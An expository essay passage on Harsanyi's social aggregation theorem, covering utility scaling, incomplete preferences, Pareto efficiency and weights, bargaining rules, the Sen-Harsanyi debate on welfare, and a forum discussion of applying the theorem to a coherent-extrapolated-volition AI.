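This fixes the weights across societies, but only if someone has already chosen the scale of each member's utility function. Multiplying one member's function by 10 would make that member's gains and losses count ten times as much, although no preference has changed. Suppose instead that the rule may use only members' preferences, so that such rescaling cannot affect the group's ranking. Mongin proves that if Strong Pareto and the other condition on the rule still hold, one member is a dictator whose strict preferences always prevail, as in Arrow's theorem.

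d’Aspremont and Mongin obtain common weights without varying anyone's preferences. They hold the preferences fixed and vary only the utility functions that represent them, and anonymity again gives equal weights. The dependence on scale is then even plainer, since only the scales differ from one list to the next.

A different approach connects the rankings of groups with different members. The extended Pareto property requires, roughly, that if two groups with no members in common both rank one lottery above another, the combined group must too. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) derives positive weights from this property for populations of at least four people. Each person's weight can depend on who they are and what they prefer, but not on who else is in the group. The cooperative's rule satisfies the property because someone who prefers wheat to barley counts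 double in every group. In *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon (1995) adds anonymity and a weakened version of Arrow's independence condition, and shows that only one rule satisfies all three conditions.

### Scaling every utility from 0 to 1

That rule is relative utilitarianism. It gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds the utilities with equal weights. Rescaling someone's utility function makes no difference, because the rule converts it back to the same 0-to-1 scale. Arrow's result does not apply to it because the group's ranking of two options can depend on how much each person likes other options.

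Peitler and Schlag illustrate the difference with an example from David Pearce. Someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, those four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer x. To compare the value of the extra toy with that of a life, Peitler and Schlag add four options that are possible but unavailable. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys.

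If we scale utilities over x and y alone, each of the first four children has a utility of 1 for x and 0 for y, and the fifth has the reverse. Option x wins 4 to 1, and the rule is majority voting. If we scale over all six options, death has a utility of 0 and 1,001 toys have a utility of 1. A child with 1,000 toys might then have a utility of 0.999. Option x still scores 4, but y scores nearly 5 and wins.

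Peitler and Schlag derive both ways of scaling from axioms. They require the group to satisfy the vNM axioms, Strong Pareto and anonymity, and then weaken one of two conditions that they find in Arrow's work. The first is that preferences about options off the menu may not affect the ranking, and weakening it leads to scaling over every possible option. The second is that removing an option from the menu may not change how the group ranks the rest, and weakening it leads to scaling over the menu. In both cases, the weakened condition applies only to options that are "comparable", meaning that each member finds some lottery over the remaining options exactly as good. Both theorems need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

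This gives equal weights a clear justification, but somebody still has to decide which options are possible. In the kindergarten, the right choice depends on including deaths among the possible options, even though nobody is proposing them. Adding an extravagant pleasure that only one child could enjoy would push that child's other utilities closer together and reduce the child's influence on every ordinary decision.

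### Equal slopes at the poverty line

Several economists have doubted that everyone's best and worst options are equally important. Luce and Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor one facing small gambles over a dollar. Defenders of the scaling reply that they treat people's extremes equally for the sake of fairness, without claiming anything about how intensely people feel. When income has no upper limit and people always want more, there may be no best option to set at 1.

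Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, raise a further worry, about people who differ in risk aversion. Matthew Adler has proposed giving a utility of 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the poverty line. Suppose two people have incomes of 0.9 and 1.1 times the poverty line, and the poorer one is more risk-averse. With income measured in multiples of the poverty line, the poorer person's utility is the square root of income, and the richer person's is income to the power 0.8. Both functions are 0 at zero income and 1 at the poverty line. Marginal utility is about 0.53 for the poorer person and 0.78 for the richer one, so moving a little money from the poorer person to the richer one would raise the sum of utilities.

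Fleurbaey and Zuber instead give everyone's utility function the same level and slope at the poverty line. In the example, this means multiplying the first function by 2 and the second by 1.25, then subtracting constants so that the two are equal at the line. The rates become about 1.05 and 0.98, and the poorer person now has priority. If everyone is risk-averse, extra income is worth more to any person below the line than to any person above it. At a given income, more risk-averse people have greater priority below the line and less above it.

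The level matters when the number of people can change. With this scaling, a more risk-averse person has lower utility than a less risk-averse one at every income except the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber think this is right because they regard risk aversion as a burden. They do not claim their proposal is unquestionably the best, and their first argument takes the poverty line as given.

The proposals disagree because they use different ideas of fairness. Relative utilitarianism gives everyone's full range of preferences equal importance, whereas Fleurbaey and Zuber give a small gain at the poverty line equal importance for everyone. Harsanyi's premises are compatible with both. A family using the theorem therefore has to decide separately how to compare one member's gains with another's.

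### Infinitely many members

A group that cares about every future generation may need to count infinitely many people, and Lin Zhou's 1997 extension of the theorem covers such groups. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) mentions another reason for the extension, which is that someone who does not know a member's preferences may want to treat that member as an infinite collection of possible types.

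If there are finitely many outcomes, allowing infinitely many members changes little. A utility function is still a finite list of numbers, so the group's utility can be written as a weighted sum of finitely many members' utilities.

With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no such sum. Suppose there is one outcome in which every generation gains, one in which none does, and one for each generation in which it alone gains. A group that cares only about complete success gives the first outcome a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Such a group violated Pareto indifference when it had two members, but here it satisfies it. A generation's chance of gaining is the chance that everyone gains plus the chance that it gains alone. The chances of gaining alone cannot add up to more than one, so they shrink towards zero for later generations, whose chances of gaining therefore approach the chance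 that everyone gains. If two lotteries give every generation the same chance of gaining, they must also give the same chance that everyone gains.

Yet no weighted sum gives this group's utility. Each generation's weight would have to be zero, because the group assigns no value to a gain by that generation alone. The group's utility is still a linear function of the members' utilities taken together, as McCarthy and colleagues' theorem implies. Here that function is the limit of the generations' chances of gaining. Strong Pareto would rule this group out, because the group is indifferent to whether a single generation gains.

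### Members who cannot always decide

If a person's preferences violate Completeness, a set of utility functions can still represent them. The person likes one lottery at least as much as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If the functions conflict, the person reserves judgment. The probabilities are still known, so this differs from having several estimates of them.

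Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to groups and members whose incomplete preferences are each represented by a set of utility functions. If the group must like one lottery at least as much as another whenever every member does, then, under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is a sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each member's set, plus a constant. Under Pareto indifference alone, which requires only that the group be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, two different functions from the same member's set may enter the sum, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight.

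The weights are also harder to determine than in Harsanyi's case, because the group can choose which of a member's functions to use as well as how heavily to weight them. The group may also be more decisive than its members. If two friends planning a holiday each have the same two utility functions, one favouring the coast and the other the mountains, neither friend can decide where to go. A planner who adopts only the coastal function satisfies the Pareto condition and sends them to the coast.

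Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle to prevent this. If no member thinks one lottery is at least as good as another, the group must not think so either. Neither friend thinks the coast is at least as good as the mountains, or the reverse, so the planner must also reserve judgment. Kurata and Nakamura assume that there is some pair of outcomes on which all the members' functions agree. They then prove that the principle holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each member's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions belongs to the group's set. If all the members share the same set, this principle and the ordinary Pareto condition together require the group to have that set too, apart from changes of zero and unit. The drawback is that the group must be undecided between two lotteries whenever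 all its members are.

McCarthy and colleagues drop both Completeness and Continuity. In one of their examples, a person cares about fame, love and money. One unit of fame and one unit of love are not comparable, but two units of either are better than one unit of the other. Money matters only as a tiebreaker, so no amount of it makes up for losing any fame or love. No ordinary utility function can describe these preferences, but a list of three numbers can, with a suitable rule for comparing lists.

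If the members and the group satisfy a strong form of Independence, Pareto indifference still makes the group's list a linear function of the members' lists. With finitely many members and suitably stronger Pareto conditions, a sum of representations of the members' preferences again represents the group's preferences. So the additive structure depends much more on Independence than on the other axioms. But a member's weight need not be a single number, since the group may treat that person's fame, love and money differently.

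### What if the group only nearly respects unanimity?

Real groups might sometimes override a unanimous preference when little is at stake. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies groups that do so only within a limit. If every member likes x at least as much as y, the group's expected utility for x may be lower than for y, but by no more than a fixed amount ε. Nascimento proves that some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with non-negative weights and an added constant, is then within ε/2 of the group's utility for every lottery. Conversely, any group whose utility stays this close to such a sum never exceeds the limit.

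The group that cares only about complete success shows how the bound works. Its worst violation involves the two coin flips, between which both members are indifferent. The group gives one flip an expected utility of 0.5 and the other 0, so ε is 0.5. By the theorem, some weighted sum must come within 0.25 of the group's utility everywhere. The sum with both weights equal to 0.5 and a constant of −0.25 does, giving A a utility of 0.75 instead of 1, B and C 0.25 instead of 0, and D −0.25 instead of 0. No other choice of weights and constant has a smaller maximum error.

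An error of 0.25 is large for a group whose utilities run only from 0 to 1. The size of ε should be judged relative to that range, because doubling the group's utility function also doubles ε. If ε is as large as the whole range, a constant comes within ε/2 of the group's utility, and all the weights may be zero. If ε is 1% of the range, the weighted sum is always within 0.5% of the range of the group's utility. Nascimento's result relaxes only the Pareto condition, so the members and the group must still satisfy the vNM axioms exactly, including Independence.

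## Does avoiding waste already make a group act like one maximiser?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies the vNM axioms. People often argue for much the same conclusion by assuming only that the group never wastes anything, meaning it never picks an option if another available option would be better for some member and worse for none. Economists call choices that avoid this kind of waste efficient, or Pareto optimal. Under certain conditions, every efficient choice maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. So it seems that any group that avoids waste might as well choose a set of weights and maximise the weighted sum.

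*A fungibility theorem* (Nisan, 2013) makes this argument about one person with several competing values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. The mathematics is the same for a group, with a member in place of each value.

### The line through an efficient choice

In a group of two, each option can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first member's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second member's on the vertical axis. These points make up the feasible set. Suppose the set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays within it. The set is convex if every lottery over the outcomes is available, because a fair coin flip between two options lies halfway between them on the graph.

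If a point P is efficient, no feasible point is better than P for both members. The points that are better for both fill the region above and to the right of P. This region and the feasible set are both convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. The line must pass through P, because P belongs to the feasible set and is also the corner of the region. It cannot slope upwards, because it would then cut into the region.

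All the points on such a line have the same weighted sum. If the line falls by two units for every unit to the right, the first member's weight is twice the second's. No feasible point lies beyond the line, so none has a higher weighted sum than P. With more than two members, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, which is why mathematicians call this the supporting hyperplane theorem. *Proof of fungibility theorem* states the result for any number of values.

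The weights are never negative, but some may be zero, in which case a point that maximises the weighted sum may not be Pareto optimal. Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *Characterizing Pareto Optima*. Suppose the feasible set is a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point (1, 0.2) maximises the sum with weights of 1 and 0, although (1, 1) is better for the second member and no worse for the first.

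If we allow only positive weights, every maximiser is efficient, but some efficient points are no longer maximisers. In a quarter-circle of radius 1, the point (1, 0) is efficient, but if the second member has any weight, moving slightly along the arc raises the sum, because the second member gains much more than the first loses. Che and colleagues prove that a point in a closed convex set is efficient exactly when it remains after a series of maximisations. Each round considers only the options that tied in the round before, and in the last round everyone's weight is positive.

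### What if nobody may flip a coin?

Suppose the two members have only three options, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and cannot randomise. The compromise, (0.4, 0.4), is efficient because switching to either of the others would hurt one member. But it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. With weights a and b, it scores 0.4(a + b), while the better of the other two scores the larger of a and b, which is at least 0.5(a + b). The argument with the line fails here because three separate points are not a convex set.

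If the members may flip a coin, they can choose an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is worth 0.5 to each of them and makes the compromise wasteful. But a group whose rules forbid coin flips can choose the compromise every time without passing up an available option that all its members prefer.

Such a group could even have a vNM utility function that ranks the compromise highest. It would then also have to rank the compromise above the coin flip, although both members prefer the coin flip. The group's choices never reveal this ranking as long as coin flips are forbidden. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) uses an axiom called "no benefit of randomization", which requires that whatever a group would choose when it cannot randomise is still among its best choices when it can. Together with efficiency, this rules out the compromise.

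The coin flip is better for both members only because their numbers are vNM utilities. A reader of Nisan's post gave an example where the numbers are quantities of goods instead. Someone can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. A coin flip between the first two gives an average of 500 units of each. But the person needs both to live, and would survive for about a day after the coin flip, compared with about 100 days on 100 units of each.

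### Different decisions, different weights

Even with a convex set, the theorem concerns one decision at a time. In an example from the discussion under another forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a group makes two decisions, one between (0, 4) and (1, 1) and the other between (1, 1) and (4, 0). A cautious group that considers only its worst-off member picks (1, 1) both times.

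Neither choice is wasteful, and each maximises some weighted sum. But choosing (1, 1) over (0, 4) requires the first member's weight to be at least three times the second's, and choosing (1, 1) over (4, 0) requires the second's to be at least three times the first's. Only weights of zero for both members would fit both decisions.

Wei Dai made this objection to Nisan in general terms. A decision procedure takes a set of feasible options and returns a choice. Even if all its choices are efficient, different sets may need different weights, and the choice may have to be found before the weights can be. Dai asked why people who had already worked out a fair bargain would calculate the matching weights and give them to a machine, which would just work out the same bargain again.

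The weights can change even if the group satisfies the vNM axioms within every decision. Peitler defends a bargaining rule of this kind, a version of relative utilitarianism that rescales each member's utility so that 0 is what that member gets without an agreement and 1 is that member's best option in the current decision. If both members get 0 when they fail to agree, (1, 1) scores 1 + ¼ in the first decision and (0, 4) scores 1. The second decision is the mirror image, so this group also picks (1, 1) both times.

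Peitler and Schlag defend letting choices depend on the menu of options by citing Amartya Sen's example of a diner who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. What seems fair to a group may likewise depend on what else is available.

### A group that multiplies

The best-known bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the option with the highest product of the members' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Economists often use it to model wage bargaining. Suppose again that having no agreement is worth 0 to each member, and that the options are (2, 0), (0, 1) and any lottery between them.

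Each certain option has a product of 0. A fair coin flip gives expected utilities of 1 and 0.5, with a product of 0.5. If (2, 0) has probability p, the product is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. The group therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to either of its possible results.

This group violates Independence even if the coin flip is fair, as did the earlier group that multiplied its members' chances of gaining. No vNM utility function can therefore represent this group's preferences. Peitler makes the same point about an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people.

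The supporting line exists here too. With weights of 1 and 2, the coin flip scores 2, but so do (2, 0), (0, 1) and every lottery between them. The group's choice maximises a weighted sum, as the theorem guarantees, but the sum gives no reason to prefer the coin flip to a certain (2, 0). With any other ratio of weights, one of the certain options would score higher than the flip.

A group can avoid waste without having a transitive ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, study a rule that compares two lotteries by drawing an outcome from each and picking a member at random. The group prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the outcome this member likes better. If each member also prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the outcome they like better, the rule satisfies the Pareto condition. For the three farm partners, it produces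 the same cycle as majority voting. But when all lotteries are available, the group still has a best choice, an equal chance of each crop.

### What would fix the weights?

One remedy is to assume, as Harsanyi did, that a single ranking satisfying the vNM axioms governs all the group's decisions. With Pareto indifference, this gives the same weighted sum for every decision. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) gives an example of what can happen to a group whose ranking doesn't satisfy Independence.

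Two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The group chooses the plan that maximises the product of their expected utilities, so it flips a coin for the health and gives each person one unit of money. The winner gets 12 and the loser gets 2, so each has an expected utility of 7.

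Suppose the first person wins the health. If the group applies its rule again, it will give both units of money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But if it always does this, each person expects only (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 before the coin flip, so both are worse off than under the group's original plan.

The group can keep to the plan if it considers the chance the loser had. Epstein and Segal calculate that after the first person wins, the group should rank the remaining options by u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ instead of u₁u₂. They see nothing wrong with a group that remembers how it reached a decision. Still, such a group's ranking of the remaining options depends on what might have happened, whereas a group that satisfies Independence can use the same weighted sum before and after the flip.

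Nisan proposes a different remedy, choosing a policy for all future decisions before knowing which ones will arise. Suppose the decision between (0, 4) and (1, 1) and the decision between (1, 1) and (4, 0) are equally likely. The cautious policy of choosing (1, 1) in either case gives each member an expected utility of 1. A policy of choosing (0, 4) in the first case and (4, 0) in the second gives each of them 2. The cautious policy is therefore wasteful, even though neither of its choices is wasteful on its own.

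The group can choose between policies at random, so the set of feasible policies is convex, and any efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. A policy's score on this sum is the average of its scores in the separate decisions, weighted by how likely each decision is. The policy therefore gets the highest score only if it maximises the same weighted sum in every decision that has some chance of arising.

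Even the multiplying group behaves this way if it commits to a whole policy by applying the product rule once. It then picks the policy that gives each member 2, and equal weights describe both of its choices. If it instead takes the two decisions separately and may randomise, it chooses lotteries worth (⅔, 2) and (2, ⅔), so each member expects 4/3.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this into a theorem. If a rule for choosing from convex sets is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition, it must be utilitarian. In a later version by Baris, as Peitler describes it, the central condition concerns an arbitrator who plans a choice for each possible feasible set before knowing which one it will be. The expected result of the plan must match what the rule would choose from the average of the sets. The product rule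 violates this condition because the plan gives each member an expected 4/3, while choosing from the average set gives each member 2. Myerson also showed that if linearity is replaced with a concavity condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives is added, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian.

Committing to a policy fixes the members' weights only for a given set of probabilities. Suppose the decision between (0, 4) and (1, 1) has a 90% chance of arising. The multiplying group's best policy is then to choose (4, 0) in the rarer decision and, in the common one, a lottery with a 4/9 chance of (1, 1) and a 5/9 chance of (0, 4). This policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities only if the first member's weight is three times the second's. Dai pressed Nisan on this point, and Nisan conceded that it was unclear whether to use one's present or earlier beliefs.

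A group may also have no probabilities for the decisions it will face. Hänni notes that the ordinary Pareto condition suits such a group, and that a group with probabilities could adopt a stricter condition. Without probabilities, nobody can show that the cautious group is wasteful. Giving up (1, 1) in both decisions would help one member and hurt the other whichever decision arose, and the group could not average the two cases.

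The members must also stick to the policy they agreed on. If the choice between (0, 4) and (1, 1) arises, the policy that was better for both in advance gives the first member 0, whereas the cautious rule would give that member 1.

### Must a machine acting for humanity add up utilities?

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a future AI. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. According to the post, the AI should scale everyone's utilities in some agreed way and add them up, because any alternative could lead to "a choice that is bad for every member of the population". On this view, designers who add a term for equality risk creating an AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

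The post's premises are that every person and the AI satisfy the vNM axioms, that the AI satisfies Weak Pareto, and that everyone has the same strict preference between at least one pair of options. These premises do imply the weighted sum, as the previous section explained.

But the conclusion depends mainly on the premise that the AI satisfies the vNM axioms. An AI that maximised the product of people's expected gains would satisfy the other two premises, provided the gains could not be negative. If everyone strictly preferred one lottery to another, the preferred lottery would have the higher product, so the AI would never choose the other when both were available. Yet it would not be maximising a fixed weighted sum. The post's warning applies only to AIs that satisfy the vNM axioms and do not add up utilities.

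The post defends the premise mainly by saying that these axioms are widely agreed to be necessary for rationality. In the comments, its author adds that if an AI sometimes overrode unanimous preferences, one could improve it by telling it to follow them, but it would then no longer satisfy the vNM axioms. The author meant this to show how bad the original AI was, but also concedes by it that an AI can respect unanimity without satisfying the axioms.

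One commenter imagined six people who all want the same indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair, but an AI that prefers rolling the die to every one of its possible outcomes violates the vNM axioms. The commenter thought most methods of combining preferences would also violate the axioms, and that this was "not inherently horrible".

The author then suggested replacing the requirement that the AI satisfy the axioms with a requirement that, whatever the probabilities of the choices it might face, no other AI would be better for everyone in expectation. The example with (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0) comes from this exchange. This argument is better than the one in the post because it shows how everyone could lose from an AI whose weights change. But it works only if people agree on the probabilities and accept the results afterwards. Dai pointed out that people might study the AI's design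 and try to shut it down if they learned that they would lose.

In Dai's example, one party wants at least 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and the other wants the same for staples. Without the AI they would fight, and each would have a 30% chance of winning. An AI that leaves neither party worse off in expectation must choose at random, giving each side at least a 30% chance, because if one side were certain to win, the other would get nothing. An AI with a vNM utility function might be willing to randomise if it were indifferent between paperclips and staples, but it could not strictly prefer randomising.

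Another participant proposed that the parties flip the coin themselves and then build an AI that maximises the winner's utility. Each party would have a 50% chance of winning, and the finished AI would satisfy the vNM axioms by giving all the weight to the winner's utility. Dai agreed that this would technically work but found it unsatisfying. The parties would have agreed to the coin flip before the AI existed, and their joint preference for it would still violate the axioms.

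## Does the theorem show that groups should maximise total welfare?

A group that satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of its members' vNM utilities. Utilitarians want the group to maximise the sum of its members' welfare, meaning how well their lives go. These goals coincide only if vNM utility measures welfare, and Amartya Sen argued that the theorem does not show this.

### When welfare is the square of utility

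Suppose we can measure welfare on a scale that starts at 0, and that each member's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare, so a member with a welfare of 25 has a utility of 5. A group that gives both its members equal weight must choose between two certain outcomes.

| Outcome | First member's welfare | Second member's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25 | 25 | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
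| Y | 81 | 0 | 81 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

The group chooses X, although Y contains more welfare. The group still satisfies the vNM axioms and Strong Pareto, so Harsanyi's premises alone do not make a group utilitarian.

The members' choices among lotteries explain the difference. Each member is indifferent between a certain welfare of 25, which has a utility of 5, and an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an expected utility of 5 (the average of 10 and 0). The gamble has an expected welfare of 50, twice the certain amount, so the members are risk-averse about welfare itself even though they maximise expected utility.

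One objection to the utilitarian reading, which can be made without mentioning welfare, is that the sum appears only because we chose to describe everyone by functions in expected-utility form. If a member's expected utilities are all non-negative, squaring them leaves the member's ranking of lotteries unchanged. Suppose V₁ and V₂ are the squared figures for the two members of a group that maximises the sum of their expected utilities. The group then maximises √V₁ + √V₂, which ranks lotteries as before but is no longer a plain sum of the numbers that describe the members. Weymark pressed this objection in 1991 in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

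In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Fleurbaey and Mongin distinguish Weymark's point from Sen's main objection. Sen objects that the theorem contains no measure of welfare apart from people's choices among lotteries. Without such a measure, the theorem cannot show that what is good for society is the sum of what is good for individuals. Sen concluded in 1977 that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

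Differences between a person's vNM utilities do not by themselves show how much each gain matters to that person. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a certain $500, and has utilities of 0 for nothing, 4 for $500 and 9 for $1,000. The first $500 adds 4 to this person's utility and the second adds 5, but Mongin and Pivato point out that this comparison only restates the preference for the gamble. If we take the square root of every lottery's expected utility, the ranking of lotteries stays the same, but the three figures become 0, 2 and 3, so the second $500 now adds less than the first.

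Mongin and Pivato also think that some critics overstate the objection. It shows only that vNM utility need not measure welfare, and it would take a separate argument to show that it doesn't. They add that part of the result still holds even if we allow every other way of numbering people's preferences. If a third member joins the group and has the same welfare in X and Y, the choice between X and Y doesn't depend on how high that welfare is. This part alone excludes some views about equality, on which the importance of helping one person depends on how everyone else is doing.

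### Acting as if one compared people

In 1955, Harsanyi answered people who doubted that anyone could compare different individuals' welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain his answer by analogy with beliefs. Someone who lacks objective probabilities, but whose choices satisfy certain axioms, acts as if they had assigned a probability to every hypothesis. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, someone whose social judgements satisfy his conditions acts as if they had compared different people's utilities, even without enough information to do so objectively.

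This leads to utilitarianism only if we also assume that such comparisons are comparisons of welfare. The group in the example acts as if raising a member from 0 to 25 mattered as much as raising a member from 25 to 100, because each change adds 5 to that member's utility. Anyone with an independent measure of welfare will see gains of 25 and 75. So Harsanyi's analogy works better against people who think welfare is not comparable than against Sen.

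Harsanyi also insisted in 1977 that his case for utilitarianism would fail only if all three of his theorems failed to support it. Mongin and Pivato note that Sen's objection also applies to the impartial observer theorem, so that theorem doesn't help here. The third, the separability theorem, doesn't use probabilities.

### What is good for people, and how much

The philosopher John Broome reads the theorem as a result about goodness instead of preference. A member's utility function then represents how good each lottery is for that member, and the group's represents how good it is overall. The Pareto condition becomes the claim that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. This reading avoids the objection that people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. It does not exclude the square roots, because how good a lottery is for someone might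 depend on the average square root of their welfare.

Broome considers a further premise to exclude them, which he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis. It holds that one lottery is at least as good for someone as another if and only if it gives that person at least as much expected welfare. Expected welfare and expected utility then rank lotteries in the same way, so welfare and utility can differ only in their zero and unit. With this premise, the group does maximise a weighted sum of its members' welfare.

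Broome admits that the premise is hard to accept as it stands. It implies that, for someone with a welfare of 50, an even chance of 100 or 0 would be just as good, and that the gamble would be better if the odds improved slightly. Many people would think it reasonable to be more careful when their whole welfare is at stake.

Broome responds to this by doubting that welfare has definite quantities before we choose how to measure it. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi similarly, arguing that it was indeterminate which quantity words like "well-being" referred to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes. A box "twice the size" of another might have twice the volume, or it might have sides twice as long, which would give it eight times the volume. Until someone settles what "size" means, neither answer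 is wrong. If welfare is like this, we may use Bernoulli's hypothesis to define quantities of welfare. The square-root example is then no longer an objection, because there was no prior quantity of welfare for utility to be the square root of.

How convincing this is depends on whether there are better ways to measure welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several alternatives. Health economists use a time trade-off, which values a state of health by how many years in it are as good as one year in good health. But this assumes that a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its years, so an extra year can never matter less because someone has already lived a long time. Another proposal is to count the smallest noticeable increases in pleasure, which implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same rise in income.

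A more general method is to have people rank exchanges of one outcome for another. If moving from a neutral outcome to a middling one is as good as moving from the middling one to a good one, the middling outcome lies halfway between the other two. This method assumes much less than the others, and I think it is the strongest alternative to gambles. If people can make such judgements consistently, and the results disagree with their attitudes to gambles, then welfare has quantities that don't depend on gambles, and Sen's objection applies again.

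Weymark responded to this reply in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He accepted that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not accept that their proposal overcomes Sen's objection.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that Bernoulli's hypothesis looks implausible at first, but suggest an indirect argument for it. They assume that welfare is measurable and comparable, and add a principle of impartiality, by which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. So a welfare of 25 for Ann and 0 for Bob is as good as the reverse. Using utilities that already include the weights, this means that

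u_Ann(25) + u_Bob(0) = u_Ann(0) + u_Bob(25).

Moving from 0 to 25 must therefore add the same amount to Ann's utility as to Bob's, and the same holds for any other two welfare levels. Everyone's utility must then be the same function of welfare, apart from an added constant.

The theorem then connects risk with inequality. If the shared function is a straight line, a gamble is as good for anyone as receiving its expected welfare for certain, and the group is utilitarian. If the function is a square root, a gamble is worse for anyone than receiving its expected welfare for certain, and the group is prioritarian, meaning that a given gain in welfare counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. The group's preference for X over Y in the first example is prioritarian.

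We still have to choose between the straight line and the curves. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that if everyone must have the same attitude to risk, there is special reason to choose neutrality, because it is symmetrical and favours neither caution nor daring. That is some reason to prefer neutrality, but not a strong one. A prioritarian can reply that losing everything is worse than failing to double what one has, so the loss and the missed gain were not symmetrical to begin with.

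### Starting from a utilitarian

Fleurbaey and Mongin respond to Sen's complaint by adding what he said was missing. They imagine an observer who already has a measure of everyone's welfare and, like the classical utilitarians, ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries without violating the vNM axioms or Pareto indifference.

In the square-root example, a utilitarian observer considers welfare levels of (25, 25), (50, 0) and (0, 50) equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also maximise a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities. Suppose these utilities are square roots of welfare, with weights a and b. Then (50, 0) scores about 7.07a and (0, 50) scores about 7.07b, so a and b must be equal. But (25, 25) then scores 10a, which matches the other scores only if both weights are zero. They can't both be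 zero, because the observer prefers more welfare to less. The members' utilities therefore cannot be square roots of their welfare.

Fleurbaey and Mongin prove this in general, provided the members' welfare varies continuously and can vary in enough different ways. Each member's welfare must then be one of that member's vNM utility functions. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions therefore also maximises a weighted sum of welfare, possibly with unequal weights, even if that observer had no prior sympathy for utilitarianism.

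They consider this better than simply assuming that people's gambles reveal differences in their welfare, which would beg the question. None of their own assumptions begs the question by itself. They also argue that Harsanyi could hardly reject the crucial assumption, since he imposed the same conditions on every social ranking.

But if we have good evidence that people are risk-averse about welfare, as in the example, a critic can argue in reverse that a classical utilitarian cannot satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions. Someone who maximises expected total welfare will prefer giving the first member an even chance of 100 or 0 to a certain 25, when the second member gets 0 either way. Both members are indifferent between these options, so this preference violates Pareto indifference.

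Another utilitarian might respect the members' caution by replacing each person's lottery with the certain welfare that the person finds equally good, then adding up the results. This utilitarian gives (100, 0) and (0, 100) a score of 100 each. A coin flip between them is worth only 25 to each member, so it scores 50. Ranking the coin flip below two equally good outcomes violates Independence. Fleurbaey and Mongin have shown that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must treat people as risk-neutral about welfare. Whether to accept the conditions is a separate question, and many who reject them do so for reasons of fairness.

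### Should a cautious person's losses count for more?

Risk-prioritarians instead accept Sen's point and still defend the sum of utilities. They assume that welfare has its own measure and that people differ in their attitudes to risking it. When the group adds up everyone's vNM utilities, it converts each person's welfare with a curve that reflects that person's own attitude to risk, whereas ordinary prioritarians use the same curve for everyone.

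Suppose a cautious member's utility is the square root of welfare, and a risk-neutral member's is welfare divided by 10. On these scales, a small gain counts equally for both when each has a welfare of 25. If both are at 0 and the group can raise only one of them to 25, it helps the cautious member, whose utility would rise by 5, compared with 2.5 for the risk-neutral member. If both are at 25 and it can raise only one to 64, it helps the risk-neutral member, whose utility would rise by 3.9, compared with 3 for the cautious member.

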